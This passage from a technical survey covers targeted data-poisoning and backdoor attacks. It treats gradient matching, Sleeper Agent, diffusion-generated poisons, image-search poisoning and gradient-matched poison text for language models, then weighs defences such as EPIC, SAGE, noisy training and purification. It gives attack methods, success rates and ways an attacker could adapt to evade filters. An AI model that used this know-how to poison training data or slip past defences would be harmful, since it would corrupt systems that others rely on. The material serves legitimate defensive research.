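The attack changes the adversarial gradient and keeps the alignment loss. If $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are training images of the source class and $p$ is the patch, the attacker matches

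$$g_{\text{adv}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(F(x_k+p,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

This attack targets many images at once. Gradient matching works poorly on many targets when they are unrelated, but patched images of one class share the class and the patch, so their gradients should be fairly similar. This similarity also explains why the attack can work on patched images the attacker has never seen.

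Souri and colleagues made two further changes:

- **Selection by gradient norm.** The attacker computes the length of each image's gradient at the surrogate's weights and perturbs the images with the longest gradients. These are mostly images that the surrogate fits poorly.
- **Retraining.** After every 50 of the 250 updates, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the current poisoned data and continues from the new weights. The poisons then have to match the adversarial gradient on networks that have already trained on poisons, as the victim will.

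Selection takes one pass through the images of the class. Retraining takes much more computation. On CIFAR-10, the four rounds of retraining add 160 epochs, while updating 500 poisons 250 times processes as many images as 2.5 epochs. Retraining also requires the whole training set, which basic gradient matching does not.

### What selection and retraining add

A backdoor's success rate is the share of patched test images from the source class that receive the adversarial label. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16.

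| Version of the attack | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19.25% | 3.01 |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% | 4.57 |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% | 5.78 |
| Random positions and selection | 63.49% | 6.13 |
| Random positions, retraining and selection | 85.27% | 5.90 |

Selection and retraining each add 20 to 30 percentage points to the success rate, whether or not the attacker also uses the other. Selection is therefore more efficient, since it takes less computation. Together, the two techniques raise the success rate to 2.5 times the rate without them, which is an increase of about 150%, not the "more than 250%" that Souri and colleagues state. Retraining for more than four rounds hardly helps, with eight rounds reaching a success rate of 86.48%.

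The poisoned networks still classified ordinary images well. Accuracy on unpatched images of the source class fell from 92.4% to 91.5%. With the patch, the networks classified 13% of these images correctly and gave almost all the others the adversarial label.

Success rates varied widely, as they did with single targets. The rate was above 95% in most trials but averaged 85%, so a minority of attacks must have been much weaker. One likely reason is that some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even when the patch is present.

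The attack weakens quickly with fewer poisons or smaller perturbations. Success fell to 72% with 250 poisons, 50% with 100 and 25% with 50. With 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 8, the success rate was 37%. But two earlier clean-label backdoors had success rates of only about 3% against networks trained from scratch in the same setting.

The poisons do not have to come from the adversarial class. When Souri and colleagues selected the images with the largest gradient norms from all ten classes, the attack succeeded 42% of the time at a budget of 1% and 67% at 3%. This could help an attacker who cannot control enough images of one class.

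Souri and colleagues tested selection only on backdoors, so their results do not show how much it would help against a single unaltered target. Other backdoor researchers also use selection. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a method that picks "hard" images by gradient norm, by loss, or by how often the network forgets them during training. In text classification, random choice is still the default for clean-label backdoors, but *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports that deliberate choice works better there too.

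### Sleeper Agent on ImageNet and on unknown architectures

On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 16, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 41% on a MobileNet-V2. Without retraining, it succeeded 22% of the time on the ResNet-18. A bound of 8 reduced the ResNet-18 success rate from 44% to 28%, and a larger patch of 45 × 45 pixels raised it to 50.5%.

The poisoned ImageNet networks had validation accuracy two to three points lower than the clean ones. The poison may not be the cause, because the clean figures seem to come from public pretrained networks, whereas Souri and colleagues trained the poisoned ones with their own schedule.

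Their black-box experiments on CIFAR-10 include a test with an ensemble that leaves out the victim's architecture. The benchmark of single-target attacks had no such test.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Four networks, victim's architecture excluded | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks, victim's architecture included | 68% | 67% | 85% |

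Poisons made on a mixed ensemble work on an architecture outside it. They work better than poisons made on a single network whose architecture differs from the victim's, even though the ensembles were not retrained. Including the victim's architecture in the ensemble still adds 25 to 30 points for MobileNet-V2 and VGG11. These results are for a backdoor with a bound of 16, so the figures for a single target at a bound of 8 could be quite different.

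How well poisons transfer between two architectures also depends on which one they were made on. Poisons made on a VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on a ResNet-18, while those made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 32% of the time on a VGG11. In *MetaPoison*, however, poisons made on a VGG network transferred badly to a ResNet, so neither architecture seems to be the better surrogate in general.

### What it costs to hide the trigger

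An attacker who puts a faint trigger into the training images can succeed with far fewer poisons. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard pattern to images of the adversarial class and later to the test image. They derive the pattern from the assumption that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, so the attacker needs no surrogate model or optimisation. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 10, the checkerboard succeeded 95.72% of the time, compared with 0.70% for Sleeper Agent.

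The gap is real but probably exaggerated. Sleeper Agent is designed for hundreds of poisons and a clearly visible patch at test time. Yang and colleagues report its success at two trigger strengths tied to the training bound, which suggests that they made its patch faint too. They measured a 0% success rate with 520 poisons on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the 44% in *Sleeper Agent* unless the set-ups differ in a way like this.

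The checkerboard attack requires a pattern that covers the whole test image and appears in every poison, whereas Sleeper Agent works with a small patch that the attacker chooses and that never appears in the training data.

### Generating the starting images

Selection can only find the best images that already exist. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, create new ones with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the network estimates the noise $n(x_t,t)$ in the current image $x_t$, which also gives a provisional clean image $\hat x_0$. Guidance changes the estimate to

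$$\hat n=n(x_t,t)+s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat x_0),$$

where $\ell$ is any loss that the final image should have a low value of, and $s(t)$ is the strength of the guidance. Because the procedure subtracts the estimated noise, it also subtracts some of the gradient of $\ell$, which nudges the image towards a lower loss.

Guided Diffusion Poisoning, or GDP, has three stages:

1. The attacker generates images under two guiding losses. A classifier's loss keeps each image recognisable as the adversarial class, and the alignment loss, at a very low strength, steers it towards a gradient like the target's.
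2. The attacker perturbs the generated images within the usual bound by ordinary gradient matching.
3. The attacker keeps the poisons with the lowest alignment loss and swaps them for randomly chosen clean images of the class.

The guidance has to be weak because the best unbounded poison is the target itself. With strong guidance, the diffusion model would tend to produce an image of the target's class that no longer fits its label. Even with weak guidance, the images take on the target's colours. In the first stage, Souri and colleagues match each image's gradient separately instead of matching the sum of the gradients, because this gave better-looking images.

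The victim models in the following results are ResNet-18s trained from scratch, and each success rate is an average over ten random pairs of target and adversarial class.

| Dataset | Poisons | Bound ε | Gradient matching | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 16 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 12 | 0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 16 | 0% | 50% |
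| ImageNet | 100 | 16 | 20% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 8 | 10% | 50% |

All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests one victim per pair. If so, 20% against 70% means two successes out of ten against seven, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. For 20% against 80%, the figure is about 2%. No single row is conclusive, but GDP did better in every one. The exact rates are much less certain than GDP's advantage, especially since ordinary gradient matching with 50 poisons reached 70% on easy targets in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

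The smaller number of poisons matters in practice on ImageNet, because 100 poisoned images make up only about 8% of the adversarial class, while a budget of 0.05% would poison about half of it.

The generated images also improve other attacks. Using them as starting points for Sleeper Agent raised its success on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons from 29% to 48%. Sleeper Agent already selects natural images by gradient norm, so generating images improved on selecting them. Success with the Bullseye objective on a six-layer network rose from 20% to 60%, with 200 poisons and a bound of 32.

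GDP's advantage over gradient matching is smaller against other architectures. With 100 poisons made on a ResNet-18, GDP succeeded 52.5% of the time on the similar ResNet-34, compared with 35% for gradient matching. On MobileNet-V2, GDP succeeded 13.75% of the time and gradient matching never succeeded.

GDP needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's, and training one takes a lot of computation and most or all of the training set. Souri and colleagues could download suitable models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but an attacker targeting a model trained on private luggage scans couldn't do this. Guided generation is also slow, and the attacker has to generate many more images than the attack will use. Souri and colleagues suggest that a general text-to-image model might work instead, but leave this for future work.

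### Whether a generated image is still a small change

In ordinary gradient matching, ε limits the difference between a poison and a real photograph, but in GDP it limits only the difference between the poison and a generated image. The poison may therefore be far from every image in the clean dataset. An ε of 16 is a looser constraint in GDP than in gradient matching, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

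How much this matters depends on how the attacker gets images into the dataset. If the attacker tampers with an existing dataset, anyone who has the original files can see that a whole image has changed. If the attacker posts new images on the web, there are no originals to compare them with, so they only have to look natural and get the right label. The bound is then useful mainly because it keeps visible noise low.

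To check the labels, Souri and colleagues asked people to sort 500 generated and 500 natural CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes without telling them which were generated. The participants' answers matched the intended label for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones. The higher figure for generated images is unsurprising, since the guidance favours images that are easy for a classifier to recognise.

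This is good evidence that GDP starts from clean-label images, but the participants saw the images before the second stage added the perturbations. They also had to name the object, which is a different task from checking whether an image was generated or contains added noise. The test used only CIFAR-10's tiny images, in which unnatural details are harder to see than in a full-size photograph.

GDP meets the clean-label condition, at least before perturbation, but not the stricter one that every poison be a slightly altered photograph. A strict comparison with gradient matching would put both methods under the same constraints, for example by letting gradient matching start from unguided generated images and keep the best.

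### Image search

Some search engines find similar images by deep hashing. A network converts each image into a short string of bits, and the engine returns the database images whose strings differ from the query's in the fewest places. In *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned such networks so that one unaltered query image would bring up images from a category the attacker chose, such as violent images.

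They match the gradient of the hashing loss on the query image, labelled with the attacker's category, using perturbed images that really belong to that category. Their objective adds a second term to the cosine:

$$(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},g_{\text{poi}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}\right)+\lambda\,\frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}-g_{\text{poi}}\|}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}.$$

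The new term favours poisons whose gradient is longer than the adversarial gradient, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to match the gradients in size as well as direction. For a fixed positive cosine $c$, the term is smallest when the poisons' gradient is $1/c$ times as long as the adversarial gradient. In the two-pixel example, the best length would be about 1.9 under the new term, compared with 0.29 under the ordinary squared distance. The term therefore favours longer gradients, as selection by gradient norm does.

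The experiments cover two hashing methods, CSQ and DPN, which train the network with different losses. The attacker had 100 poisons and a bound of 16 on CIFAR-10, and 65 poisons and a bound of 8 on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The surrogate trained on 10% or 20% of the data. Each cell gives the success rate with the cosine alone, then with the added term.

| Hashing method and dataset | Surrogate has 10% of the data | Surrogate has 20% of the data |
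|---|---|---|
| CSQ, CIFAR-10 | 32.2% → 38.6% | 42.4% → 61.3% |
| CSQ, ImageNet classes | 52.2% → 78.2% | 20.0% → 66.3% |
| DPN, CIFAR-10 | 54.0% → 54.5% | 77.4% → 78.4% |
| DPN, ImageNet classes | 79.5% → 82.6% | 77.5% → 89.8% |

The added term helped CSQ a lot and DPN much less. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning for each method, since setting it to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 cut DPN's success from 80% to 57%. The cosine-only attack on CSQ did much worse on the ImageNet classes when the surrogate had more data. This is odd, and it suggests that the results vary more than their small error margins indicate.

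These rates are not comparable with poison success rates in classification, because an attack here counts as successful if more than 30% of the first 40 results belong to the attacker's category. As many as 27 of the 40 can still be harmless. Without poisoning, less than 2% of cases met this threshold, so the poisons clearly work.

Poisons made on an ensemble of four architectures again did poorly on an unknown one, succeeding 16% to 20% of the time on a VGG11, which was not in the ensemble. But the rate was only slightly higher, at 22%, on a VGG16, which was in the ensemble.

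### Marks that reveal who used a dataset

*Data Taggants*, by Bouaziz and colleagues, lets the owner of a dataset mark it using noise images as secret keys. Each key gets its own share of the altered training images, and every image in that share carries the key's label. Each altered image therefore has to serve only one key, whereas an attacker who matches the combined gradient of several targets uses the same poisons for all of them.

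The results also suggest how well a true targeted attack would work against a transformer trained from scratch. Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet with a bound of 16 and trained small vision transformers with heavy augmentation.

| Secret keys | Chosen label ranked first | Chosen label in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary test photographs | 0% | 27.5% |

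Noise images are much easier targets than photographs. As poisoning, the attack on photographs failed completely, but the marks were still strong enough to show that a model had trained on the data. Augmentation explains part of the difficulty. When both the owner and the user of the data applied only simple augmentation, the chosen label ranked first for 57.5% of the noise keys. The ten keys also shared one budget, so an attacker who spent all of it on one photograph might do better.

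### Text for language models

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The owner of a dataset chooses a secret prompt of random tokens and a random response. The adversarial gradient is the gradient of the loss on that response after that prompt. The poisons are other texts whose ordinary training gradient points the same way, so the secret prompt and response never appear in the training data.

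Text is harder to optimise than images because a token cannot change by a small amount. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore optimise a probability distribution over all tokens at each position of the poison. They feed the model an average of the tokens' internal representations, weighted by these probabilities, which can be differentiated. At the end, they draw actual tokens from the distributions. The method has no equivalent of the perturbation bound used for images, and the resulting poisons are mostly gibberish that a standard quality filter easily detects.

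They then trained new models from random weights on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens came from poisons. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely predictions. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model and four secrets with five-token responses, the probability of a result this good by chance was about $10^{-55}$, which corresponds to matching about 17 of the 20 secret tokens if the owner checks the 20 most likely predictions at each position.

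That is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the poisoned text, but it does not mean the model would reliably write the response, because a token can be on the list without being the model's first choice. The secret prompts are also random strings, which are probably easy targets for the same reason as the noise keys. The experiment did not test making a model give a planned answer to an ordinary question, which would probably be harder.

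Larger models were more susceptible and also made better surrogates. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, poisons made on a model of the same size gave a chance probability of about $10^{-3}$, while poisons made on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave about $3\times10^{-11}$. All these models share the same architecture family and the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues do not expect the poisons to transfer automatically to a model with a different tokeniser, which would split the same text differently.

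## Defences and what they cost

A victim usually doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the data, so a defence has to run on every training set, clean or not. A defence that lowers accuracy by five percentage points adds 500 errors on every 10,000 ordinary images in order to prevent one planned error. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.) recommends securing the whole data pipeline so that poisons never get in. A victim who scrapes the web can't do that, and has to remove suspicious images, alter every image, change how the network learns or try to repair the network after training.

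### Filters that look for outliers

Most filters look for images whose features are unusual for their class. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the images farthest along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their features and removes the smaller group. Deep k-NN removes an image if most of its nearest neighbours in feature space have a different label.

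These filters suit feature collision because it moves poisons away from their own class and towards the target. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested them on the bullseye attack against victims that retrained only the last layer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering each cut poison success from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know.

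Outlier filters have less to detect when poisons are made by gradient matching. Only the poisons' combined gradient has to match the target's, so no individual poison needs to resemble the target or move away from its own class. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of its class and from the target, and found that the poisons were distributed like clean images. They also counted the images an outlier filter would remove from CIFAR-10, averaging over six attacks with a budget of 4% and a bound of 16.

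| Method | Images removed | Poisons among them | Clean images among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | 500 | 248 | 252 |
| Random choice | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Outlier filter | 1,000 | 467 | 533 |
| Random choice | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The figures for random choice imply that the filter examined only the adversarial class, in which 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisons. Even so, removing 500 images caught 248 poisons and left 1,752, three and a half times the number in a standard attack with a 1% budget. A defender who did not know which class was adversarial would have to remove 500 images from each of the ten classes to catch the same 248.

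If a filter scores how unusual an image looks, an attacker who knows the filter can do even better by adding that score to the attack objective, so that the optimisation also makes the poisons look normal.

### Filters that compare gradients

A filter might find the poisons more easily by comparing gradients instead of features. EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, does this during training. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, it picks images called medoids in each class, so that every image's gradient is close to that of some medoid. It assigns each image to the nearest medoid, drops any medoid with no other image in its group, and repeats this every few epochs. To save computation, it uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer.

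For example, suppose the gradients are single numbers and six images have gradients of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1 and 9. With three medoids, one optimal choice is 0.1, 5 and 9. The image at 9 is alone in its group, so EPIC drops it.

Poisons with a common aim can still be isolated from one another. In the earlier example, 500 poisons with a cosine of 0.1 each reached a combined alignment of 0.91, although the cosine between any two of them is only 0.01.

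EPIC also relies on the finding that the attack depends on a small share of the poisons. Training on different subsets showed that about 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons were enough for the attack to succeed, and that it failed without them. A search over many subsets may find one that works partly by luck, so the true share could be larger. The effective poisons did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and filters based on either measure removed mostly clean images.

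EPIC's developers tested it in 2022 on the 100 benchmark attacks against a ResNet-18, with a 1% budget, a bound of 8 and 200 epochs of training. The percentage after EPIC's name is the share of images it picks as medoids.

| Defence | Poison success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
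| Noisy training | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

With 10% medoids, EPIC stops nearly all the attacks but lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points. Using more medoids prevents only one or two more successful attacks in every 100 and lowers accuracy by several more points.

Spectral signatures also did fairly well, which is surprising if outlier filters do little better than chance. But one experiment counted the poisons removed, while the other counted successful attacks. If only a few poisons matter, a filter could miss most of the poisons and still stop the attack by removing those few.

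Short training runs can make a defence look better than it is. Without any defence, the same attacks succeeded only 25% of the time when training lasted 40 epochs instead of 200. Longer training helped the attack here but hurt it, by a smaller amount, in the tests of the sharpness step, so the effect of training length evidently depends on the set-up.

EPIC's developers also prove that, under certain conditions, the training loss falls much as it would on the full data if the dropped images contribute little to the full gradient. The proof does not guarantee that EPIC drops the poisons. To get past EPIC, an attacker would have to make effective poisons whose gradients form clusters. The developers argue that this would take too much computation or weaken the attack, but they did not test it, and they leave the choice of better starting images to future work.

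### Comparing images with verified poisons

*SAGE*, published in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop, starts from a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the set has two clean images from each class and two poisons, 22 images in total. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and the filter compares each unverified image with the 22 verified ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, the estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

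$$\hat v_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

The filter removes the image if this score is at least 0.5. A larger scale $\tau$ gives the closest matches more weight. With a $\tau$ of 13, an image whose similarity is 0.6 to both poisons and 0.4 to all 20 clean images gets a score of 0.57, so the filter removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.55, the score would be 0.41 and the image would stay.

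No part of the filter is fitted to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit to them. The network takes about 30 minutes to train and can be reused, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

The results below are averages over 20 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisons and a bound of 16. Meta-Sift, a method for selecting a clean subset of the data, is used here to remove the 1,000 images it ranks least likely to be clean.

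| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Poison success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

Across bounds of 8, 16 and 22, SAGE reduced poison success from 75–100% to at most 5%. The filter found 480 of 500 poisons, which is strong evidence that it recognises them, at least when two poisons are available for comparison.

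The success rates and accuracies are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the training set, yet the victims it defended lost almost five points of accuracy. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, which suggests that the defended and undefended victims trained under different conditions. SAGE may therefore lower accuracy by less than the five points in the table. In tests on backdoor attacks, where every victim used the same training recipe, it lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

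A difference in training could also explain some of the drop in poison success. Deep k-NN left 461 poisons in the data, but only two of the 20 attacks succeeded. In the 40-epoch benchmark tests of 2022, deep k-NN reduced success only from 25% to 21%. Training victims on the unfiltered data with the same recipe as the defended ones would show how much of the drop comes from filtering.

EPIC's drawbacks look much larger here than in its developers' tests. It removed 40% of the training set but only 60 poisons, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have removed about 200. The attack still usually failed. This fits the claim that only about 40 poisons are effective, provided that most of those 40 were among the 60 removed, but nobody checked whether they were.

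The main practical difficulty with SAGE is getting the verified poisons. To find two, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to inspect an average of 200 random images at CIFAR-10's 1% budget, and 4,000 at ImageNet's 0.05%. In an earlier study that *SAGE* cites, professional annotators missed over 86% of similar poisons. At that rate, finding two would take about 1,400 images even on CIFAR-10, so the expert would need something better than visual inspection.

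The clean examples also have to cover all the classes. In one comparison, the filter removed roughly 200 clean images when the examples were balanced and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen randomly. The developers did not test the filter with a poison among the supposedly clean examples.

The tests of SAGE did not include attacks adapted to evade it. An attacker could penalise similarity to known poisons, or make the poisons different from one another. The second approach would work even without access to the filter's network, because SAGE depends on poisons resembling each other. It would probably make each poison weaker, but nobody has measured by how much.

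### Adding noise to the gradients

Differentially private SGD limits how much a network can learn from any one image. In the standard form, the victim shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, averages the gradients over the batch and adds random noise. With enough noise, nobody can reliably tell from the finished network whether one image was in the training set. But the guarantee weakens with each additional image, so it provides little assurance against 500 poisons used together.

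The noise has to be strong because the attack works through many small steps. If the poisons push the target by the same amount at every step, the total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total effect of independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Over the 15,600 steps of a 40-epoch CIFAR-10 run, the noise in each step would have to be about 125 times as large as the push to have a comparable effect. Noise of that size also prevents the network from learning much of what it otherwise would from the clean images.

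*Witches' Brew* reports that bringing poison success below 15% on CIFAR-10 required losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. In later benchmark tests, noisy training cut poison success to 2%, but accuracy fell by 22 points in 40-epoch runs and by 14 points in 200-epoch runs.

The experiments in *Witches' Brew* do not have the standard privacy guarantee, because the victim shortens the average gradient of each batch instead of each image's gradient. With a maximum length of 1 and batches of 128, changing one image could change the shortened batch gradient by as much as 2. Shortening each image's gradient before averaging would reduce this limit to 2/128. Shortening only the average therefore requires noise 128 times as strong to hide one image equally well.

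An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it by shortening the poisons' gradient in the same way while making them, and adding fresh noise of the same strength at every update. The optimisation then favours perturbations that work on average despite the noise, much as differentiable augmentation favours ones that survive cropping. Geiping and colleagues found that this simple change works well as a counter-attack. Success rates measured with an unprepared attacker therefore overstate the protection.

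### Altering the images

Mix-Up blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

When Mix-Up blends a poisoned image equally with another image ($\lambda = 0.5$), a perturbation of 16 shrinks to 8. In the experiments on the sharpness step, Mix-Up reduced the success rate of plain gradient matching from 73.1% to 58.4%, and that of the version with the sharpness step from 80.1% to 65.5%, so most attacks still succeeded. An attacker could also blend the poisons with other images while making them, because it is easy to compute gradients through the blending.

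Instead of blending images, the victim can add noise designed to do little harm. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) observe in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that a poison's gradient is very sensitive to its pixels. To give a correctly labelled image an unusual gradient while changing its pixels only slightly, the attacker has to find a point where the training loss is much higher than at nearby points. Another small change to the pixels can move the image away from that point and spoil the gradient match.

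The victim first trains for about five epochs, then looks for the largest noise $u_i$ that leaves the network's prediction for each image almost unchanged:

$$u_i=\arg\min_{\|u\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+u)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|u\|_2.$$

The first term measures the change in the predicted probabilities, and the second rewards larger noise. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\zeta$ is the maximum change to any pixel. For the rest of training, the victim adds this fixed noise to each image, together with a little random noise that is different every time. The fixed noise falls mainly on parts of the image where the network tolerates large changes. The random noise is meant to disrupt perturbations elsewhere.

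Liu and colleagues report that the defence makes gradient matching ineffective with only a slight drop in accuracy, and that noise made with one architecture also protects others. They argue that an attacker can't adapt because there are far too many possible combinations of random noise. But an attacker only has to average over random samples, which is how gradient matching already copes with random crops and noisy gradients. Experiments would be needed to show whether poisons made this way still fit within the perturbation bound.

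A victim can also purify the data by rebuilding every image with a generative network before training. PureGen, an earlier method, does this using the dynamics of generative models. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) needs only one pass per image. It converts each image into codes from a fixed list and then reconstructs the image from those codes.

Small perturbations tend to disappear in the conversion, much as they do in rounding. If the only available values were 100 and 120, a perturbation that raised 103 to 108 would disappear, because both round to 100. One that raised 108 to 113 would survive, because 113 rounds to 120.

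*PUREVQ-GAN* reports poison success of 0% to 1.64%, accuracy of 91% to 95%, and purification 50 times faster than with diffusion models. These ranges combine different attacks, so they do not give the exact result for gradient matching. They would still place purification among the defences with the smallest drawbacks, if it also works against an attack adapted to it. An attacker who knows the purifier could run the poisons through it during optimisation. The purifier's rounding step has no useful derivative, but networks of this type already use an approximation to train through it, and the attacker could use the same one.

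### Training against simulated poisons

The victim can also attack its own network during training and teach it to resist. Geiping and colleagues adapted this idea from adversarial training against altered test images. For every batch, their method does the following:

1. It randomly divides the batch into images to poison and images to use as targets. The share to poison is $s$ on average.
2. It gives the targets a temporary adversarial label, which is the most common label among the images to poison.
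3. It makes five gradient-matching updates to the first group, using the network's current weights.
4. It trains the network on both groups with their correct labels.

The network trains on poisons and their intended targets together and learns to classify both correctly. The defender doesn't need to know the real target or have any data known to be clean. The defender makes only five updates, compared with the attacker's 250, but has the advantage of using the actual network, while the attacker has only a surrogate.

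The defended network also tended to assign a poison to the target's class, despite the poison's label, when the poison came close to the target in feature space. The poison then behaved like a mislabelled image of the target's class and no longer pulled the target into the class given by the poison's label.

The 2022 comparison in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* shows the drawbacks of this protection on CIFAR-10, using 20 attacks, a bound of 16 and 40 epochs of training.

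| Defence | Poison success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92.01% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.25 | 35% | 91.21% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 10% | 90.58% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 0% | 87.97% |
| EPIC, 10% | 10% | 91.15% |
| EPIC, 20% | 0% | 89.07% |

Simulated poisons and EPIC offer similar trade-offs here. With 20 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for a 0% success rate reaches 16%, which is too wide to distinguish complete protection from occasional failure. The two defences differ more clearly in training time. In the 40-epoch tests at a bound of 8, simulated poisons increased training time from 15 minutes to about two hours or more, while training with EPIC took at most 22 minutes.

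The defence needs extra computation, but there is stronger evidence that it withstands an adapted attacker. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker train the surrogate with the same defence and settings, which was the best adaptation they found. Gradient matching still succeeded in none of 20 trials at an $s$ of 0.75. They also tried simulating the defence while making the poisons, but this obscured the gradients and weakened the attack. A better adaptation may still exist, but the EPIC and SAGE papers only discuss adapted attacks and do not run any.

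The defence against gradient matching also helped against other attacks, reducing MetaPoison's success from 69.5% to 10%. It still reduced the success of gradient matching when the attacker poisoned far more than 1% of the data, up to 10%, at which point every CIFAR-10 image in the adversarial class is a poison. Filters are unlikely to work in that case because the class contains no clean images for comparison.

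The defender has to choose a perturbation bound in advance. An attacker who exceeds it, or who starts from generated images, may produce poisons unlike any the defender simulated.

### Voting among separate networks

A better attack could defeat any of these defences. But a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation makes such a proof possible by dividing the training set into separate parts, training one network on each and taking a vote over their predictions.

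Suppose nine networks, each trained on a different part of the data, classify a picture of an airplane, and seven vote "airplane" and two vote "frog". Each training image belongs to only one part, so altering one image can change only one vote. Two poisons could narrow the result to five to four, which is still "airplane", but a third could change the winner. The prediction is therefore certified against two poisons, however the attacker makes them.

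In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction is safe from $P$ altered images as long as

$$n_1-n_2>2P.$$

This assumes that altering an image doesn't move it to another part. If the method assigns images to parts by their pixel values, an altered image may move, which can change two votes, so the required lead doubles.

Gradient matching uses too many poisons for such a certificate to be practical. Against 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, even a unanimous vote would need 1,001 networks, each trained on about 50 images, or five per class. Against the roughly 640 poisons of the main ImageNet attack, it would need at least 1,281 networks, each trained on about 1,000 images, or one per class. Networks trained on so little data would be far too inaccurate to vote unanimously, so even more would be needed.

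The method would need fewer networks against fewer poisons. But even against 100 poisons on ImageNet, it would have to split the training set among at least 201 networks, leaving each with about six images per class, which is too few to train it well. Training them all would not necessarily take more computation than training one network, because each image still goes through only one network per epoch. But classifying a new image would take 201 passes instead of one.

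A vote among a few networks, each trained on a random part of the data, might stop some attacks, though it would not certify anything. But the networks might all make the error the attacker intended, because random division leaves about the same share of poisons in each part, and gradient matching on ImageNet still worked when a random half of the training data was removed.

### Defences against generated poisons

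Most of these tests use poisons that start from ordinary photographs. In 2024, Souri and colleagues tested three defences against Guided Diffusion Poisoning, which starts from generated images. They used only 50 poisons on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16.

| Defence | Poison success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
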